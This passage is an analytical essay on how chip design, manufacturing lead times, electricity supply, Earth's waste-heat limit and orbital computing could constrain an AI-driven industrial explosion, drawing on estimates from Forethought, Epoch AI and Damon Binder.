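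A start-up claims that AI agents invented a whole processor architecture, called Frostbite. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that in simulations Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a comparison chip, or 3.83 times on the 15 tests without AI tuning. The comparison chip was a simple in-order core, which executes instructions strictly in sequence, and no factory had yet made a Frostbite chip. *Silicon is starting to design silicon* (Tom's Hardware) reports that people still define the architecture of commercial chips and make the fundamental decisions.

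### How much faster design is worth

Sequoia Capital says a leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months to design. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Broadcom took about nine months to get their Jalapeño chip ready for the factory, and that AI is shortening the usual cycle of 18 to 24 months to less than a year. One fast project doesn't show how much of the time saved was due to AI, but AI is clearly making chip design faster.

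Manufacturing sets a minimum on the time needed to develop a new chip. A wafer takes about three months to pass through an advanced factory because it goes through more than a thousand steps, and engineers then have to test the finished chips. Suppose design takes 18 months, manufacturing three and testing three. If AI cuts design to a week, the cycle falls from 24 months to a little over six, so new chips appear just under four times as often. A mistake that appears only in the finished chips adds another three months of manufacturing, however fast AI finds the cause.

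More frequent designs don't guarantee faster progress, either. Nvidia's GB200 did no more work per transistor than the H100. AI might find improvements that Nvidia's engineers missed, but design alone can only rearrange the transistors the factory can make. Denser transistors need a new manufacturing process, which engineers develop by running thousands of test wafers. An AI could choose better tests, and simulations could replace some of them, but each remaining test takes weeks.

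Cheaper design would save little per chip on products that sell in large numbers. Sequoia Capital estimates that a 3-nanometre chip costs $600 million to $650 million to design, and that labour accounts for 50% to 70% of the total. Removing all of the labour cost would save about $400 million, or $40 a chip for a product that sells ten million units. An H100 cost $26,000 in 2025. The saving would help specialised chips with small markets much more. These chips might be several times as efficient at one task, but that gain still falls within the roughly 200-fold headroom of present transistors.

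### Forethought's estimate for production

Building more chips has much more room to grow. Forethought measured that room by the energy available to run them, in three steps.

1. AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could rise about 100-fold, to between 10% and 30%.
2. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Multiplying the two gives 300,000, which Forethought rounds down to five orders of magnitude.
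3. Collecting all of the Sun's output would add another factor of a billion, or nine orders of magnitude.

World electricity generation averages about 3.5 × 10¹² watts, so Forethought's starting share is 3.5 to 10 gigawatts. Multiplying that by 300,000 gives 1 to 3 × 10¹⁵ watts. Generating this much power with solar panels at today's efficiency would require covering an area at least the size of Africa. The further nine orders of magnitude would require a swarm of collectors around the Sun. Both figures are limits on supply, and neither includes an estimate of construction time.

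Human-level AI may not need nearly this much power. *But won't we run out of data*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a lack of electricity will probably not stop AI, because a human body runs on 100 watts. Today's chips also need about 100 watts to match Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation, so on paper the electricity that data centres used in 2025 could power 550 million such minds. Power therefore matters less for reaching human-level AI than for how fast the number of machines can grow afterwards.

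### Which constraint binds first

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts, and AI accounted for only part of that. Increasing that total takes years of construction.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Processing a wafer | About 3 months |
| Designing a leading-edge chip | 18 to 36 months, 9 at best so far |
| Building a data centre of about a gigawatt | About 2 years |
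| Building a chip factory and reaching volume production | 3 to 4 years |
| Connecting a new power plant to the US grid | About 5 years from the request |

TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there at the end of 2024. Data center developers can avoid waiting for a grid connection by burning gas on site, but by 2025 the makers of large gas turbines had already sold most of their output for the next several years.

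A rough calculation shows whether processors or power will run short first. TSMC originally planned the Arizona factory for 20,000 wafers a month. At 60 H100-sized chips per wafer, with two-thirds of them working, it could make 9.6 million chips a year. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so a year's output would need 13 gigawatts, as much as 13 of the largest data centres of 2026. Average world electricity generation grows by roughly 100 gigawatts a year. The chips from seven or eight such factories, making only AI chips, would use up all of that growth.

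So power looks like a tighter limit than processor factories. Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* reached the same conclusion in a more detailed analysis of whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. That is faster than mobile phones spread in the 1980s (twofold a year) or solar power in the 2000s (1.5-fold). The report estimated that power would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and chip manufacturing one of about 9 × 10²⁹.

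Memory is the exception, as the 2026 shortage shows, but new factories should ease that within a few years. Power will therefore probably be the main constraint by the end of the decade. An AI that thinks faster could speed up some of this work by drawing up plans, permit applications and factory schedules in hours. But concrete would still take time to set, and the turbines come from factories that also take years to expand.

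### The case for an industrial explosion

Those lead times apply when people do the building. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* argues that AI could eventually automate physical work too, so that factories and robots build more factories and robots. In the first of three stages, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold as workers do their jobs better, companies are run better and more people take manual jobs. Next, robots take over the manual work and begin building more robots. In the last stage, very small machines do the building, perhaps doubling in number within days or weeks.

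The paper estimates how fast robots could reproduce at first by comparing manufacturers' output with their physical capital. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so at that rate the sector makes enough to replace its capital in about two years. Better management by AI might reduce that to a year. The paper predicts that this explosion in robot production will start later than the one in software and go more slowly, because robots improve more slowly than AI and take longer to build than software takes to train.

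Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, made a more detailed estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder used standard data on what each American industry buys from the others and concluded that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

Electricity is the slowest part of that economy to reproduce, so in *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* Binder asked how fast an energy system could copy itself if speed were the only goal. His design uses thin solar panels that last one year instead of 25. With storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, making the system takes 0.9 megajoules for every watt it delivers. A watt is one joule a second, so the system generates the energy used to make it in 900,000 seconds, or just over ten days. After allowing for the factories and supply-chain delays, he estimates that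 capacity could double every 16 days. The design depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet produces at scale. Reaching around 100 terawatts would also use up known reserves of caesium and iodine, though he expects substitutes.

He concedes that chips might be a tighter constraint than energy, because they have longer supply chains and are harder to analyse from first principles. His industry data give computing a payback time of only ten days, but that figure compares the value of equipment with the value of output and leaves out how long a factory takes to open. The delay can be added with the formula Binder uses for energy. If g is the growth rate, P the payback time and L the delay, all in years, then

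g × P × e^(gL) = 1.

A ten-day payback allows a doubling every week if there is no construction delay, but only every seven months if the delay is three years. Doubling every seven months would still be an explosion by any ordinary standard, so a critic who wants to rule one out has to show that payback times are longer, as well as that construction is slow.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) raises a broader objection to the many forecasts that go straight from automated AI research to nanotechnology and swarms of solar collectors within a few years. These forecasts treat a shortage of very capable workers as the only obstacle. Epoch AI accepts that AI could plausibly become far better than human experts very quickly. But it argues that how soon a technology arrives also depends on how hard it is to develop, and almost no one has worked this out for specific cases.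 It recommends defining one technology precisely, stating what the AI workers can do, and estimating the time and resources they would need.

Binder's solar design is the only public example Epoch AI knows of, and nobody seems to have done the same for a chip factory. That is the most important gap in the case for an industrial explosion in computing. A chip factory depends on lithography machines, ultra-pure chemicals and thousands of specialised suppliers, and a robot economy would have to copy all of them or invent replacements. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum was roughly right to add that Binder's analyses show such an explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood".

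### The Earth's heat limit

If machines did multiply this way, heat would eventually limit how many could run on Earth. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat, and the planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space.

The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. One per cent of that is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, more than 20,000 times what data centres used in 2025. Spread over the planet's surface, it comes to about 2.4 watts per square metre, close to the warming effect of the carbon dioxide people have added to the air since the Industrial Revolution.

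Because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, the Earth must become about 0.25% warmer to radiate 1% more heat. It radiates as if it were at 255 kelvins, so that is an increase of 0.6°C. Feedbacks, such as extra water vapour and melting ice, roughly triple this to a little under 2°C, in addition to the warming from greenhouse gases. Waste heat equal to 10% of absorbed sunlight would warm the Earth by about 6°C even before feedbacks. So 1% is a reasonable limit, though people might well want a lower one.

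The result depends on the power source. Nuclear power stations turn only about a third of their heat into electricity, so they would reach the 1% line when computers were using 4 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 7,000 times the 2025 figure. Solar panels mostly capture sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, and on dark ocean they would add almost no heat. But pale desert reflects about 35% of sunlight, while a panel reflects only about 8%. Out of every 100 watts of sunlight, a panel there absorbs 27 more than the sand did and produces perhaps 20 watts of electricity, so a computer running on that electricity can warm the planet by more than the power it uses.

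Data-centre power would have to double a little over 14 times to grow 20,000-fold and reach the heat limit. At 15% growth a year, that would take about 70 years. If power doubled every year, as in Binder's automated economy, it would take 14. Chips would also become more efficient in the meantime, and a 200-fold improvement would raise the total gain in computing at the limit to more than 4 million-fold, or 22 doublings. The heat limit is therefore a serious obstacle to decades of explosive growth on Earth, but not to the first several orders of magnitude.

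### Computing in orbit

A computer in orbit avoids the Earth's heat limit because it radiates its heat into space and sends down only data. Beaming electricity from orbit to computers on the ground would still release the heat on Earth. The company Starcloud put an H100 chip into orbit in November 2025 to test the idea of computing in space.

An orbiting computer has no air or water around it, so it can lose heat only by radiation. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* suggests that this would make reversible computing more useful in orbit than on Earth. But powering the computer would take more area than cooling it. A flat panel at 27°C radiates about 920 watts per square metre, counting both sides, so a one-gigawatt computer needs around 1.1 square kilometres of radiator, ignoring the heat the radiator absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. Solar panels that convert a quarter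 of the sunlight into electricity would have to cover 2.9 square kilometres to power it.

Weight is a bigger obstacle. If panels and radiators weighed three kilograms per square metre, which is optimistic, those for one gigawatt would weigh about 12,000 tonnes without the chips. A rocket that carries 100 tonnes would need 120 flights to launch them. Launching enough for a few gigawatts is conceivable. Matching the 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts of the Earth's heat limit would take about 14 billion tonnes, which is more than seven years of the world's steel production. Growth beyond that would probably need factories in space, which nobody has built yet, using material from the Moon or the asteroids.
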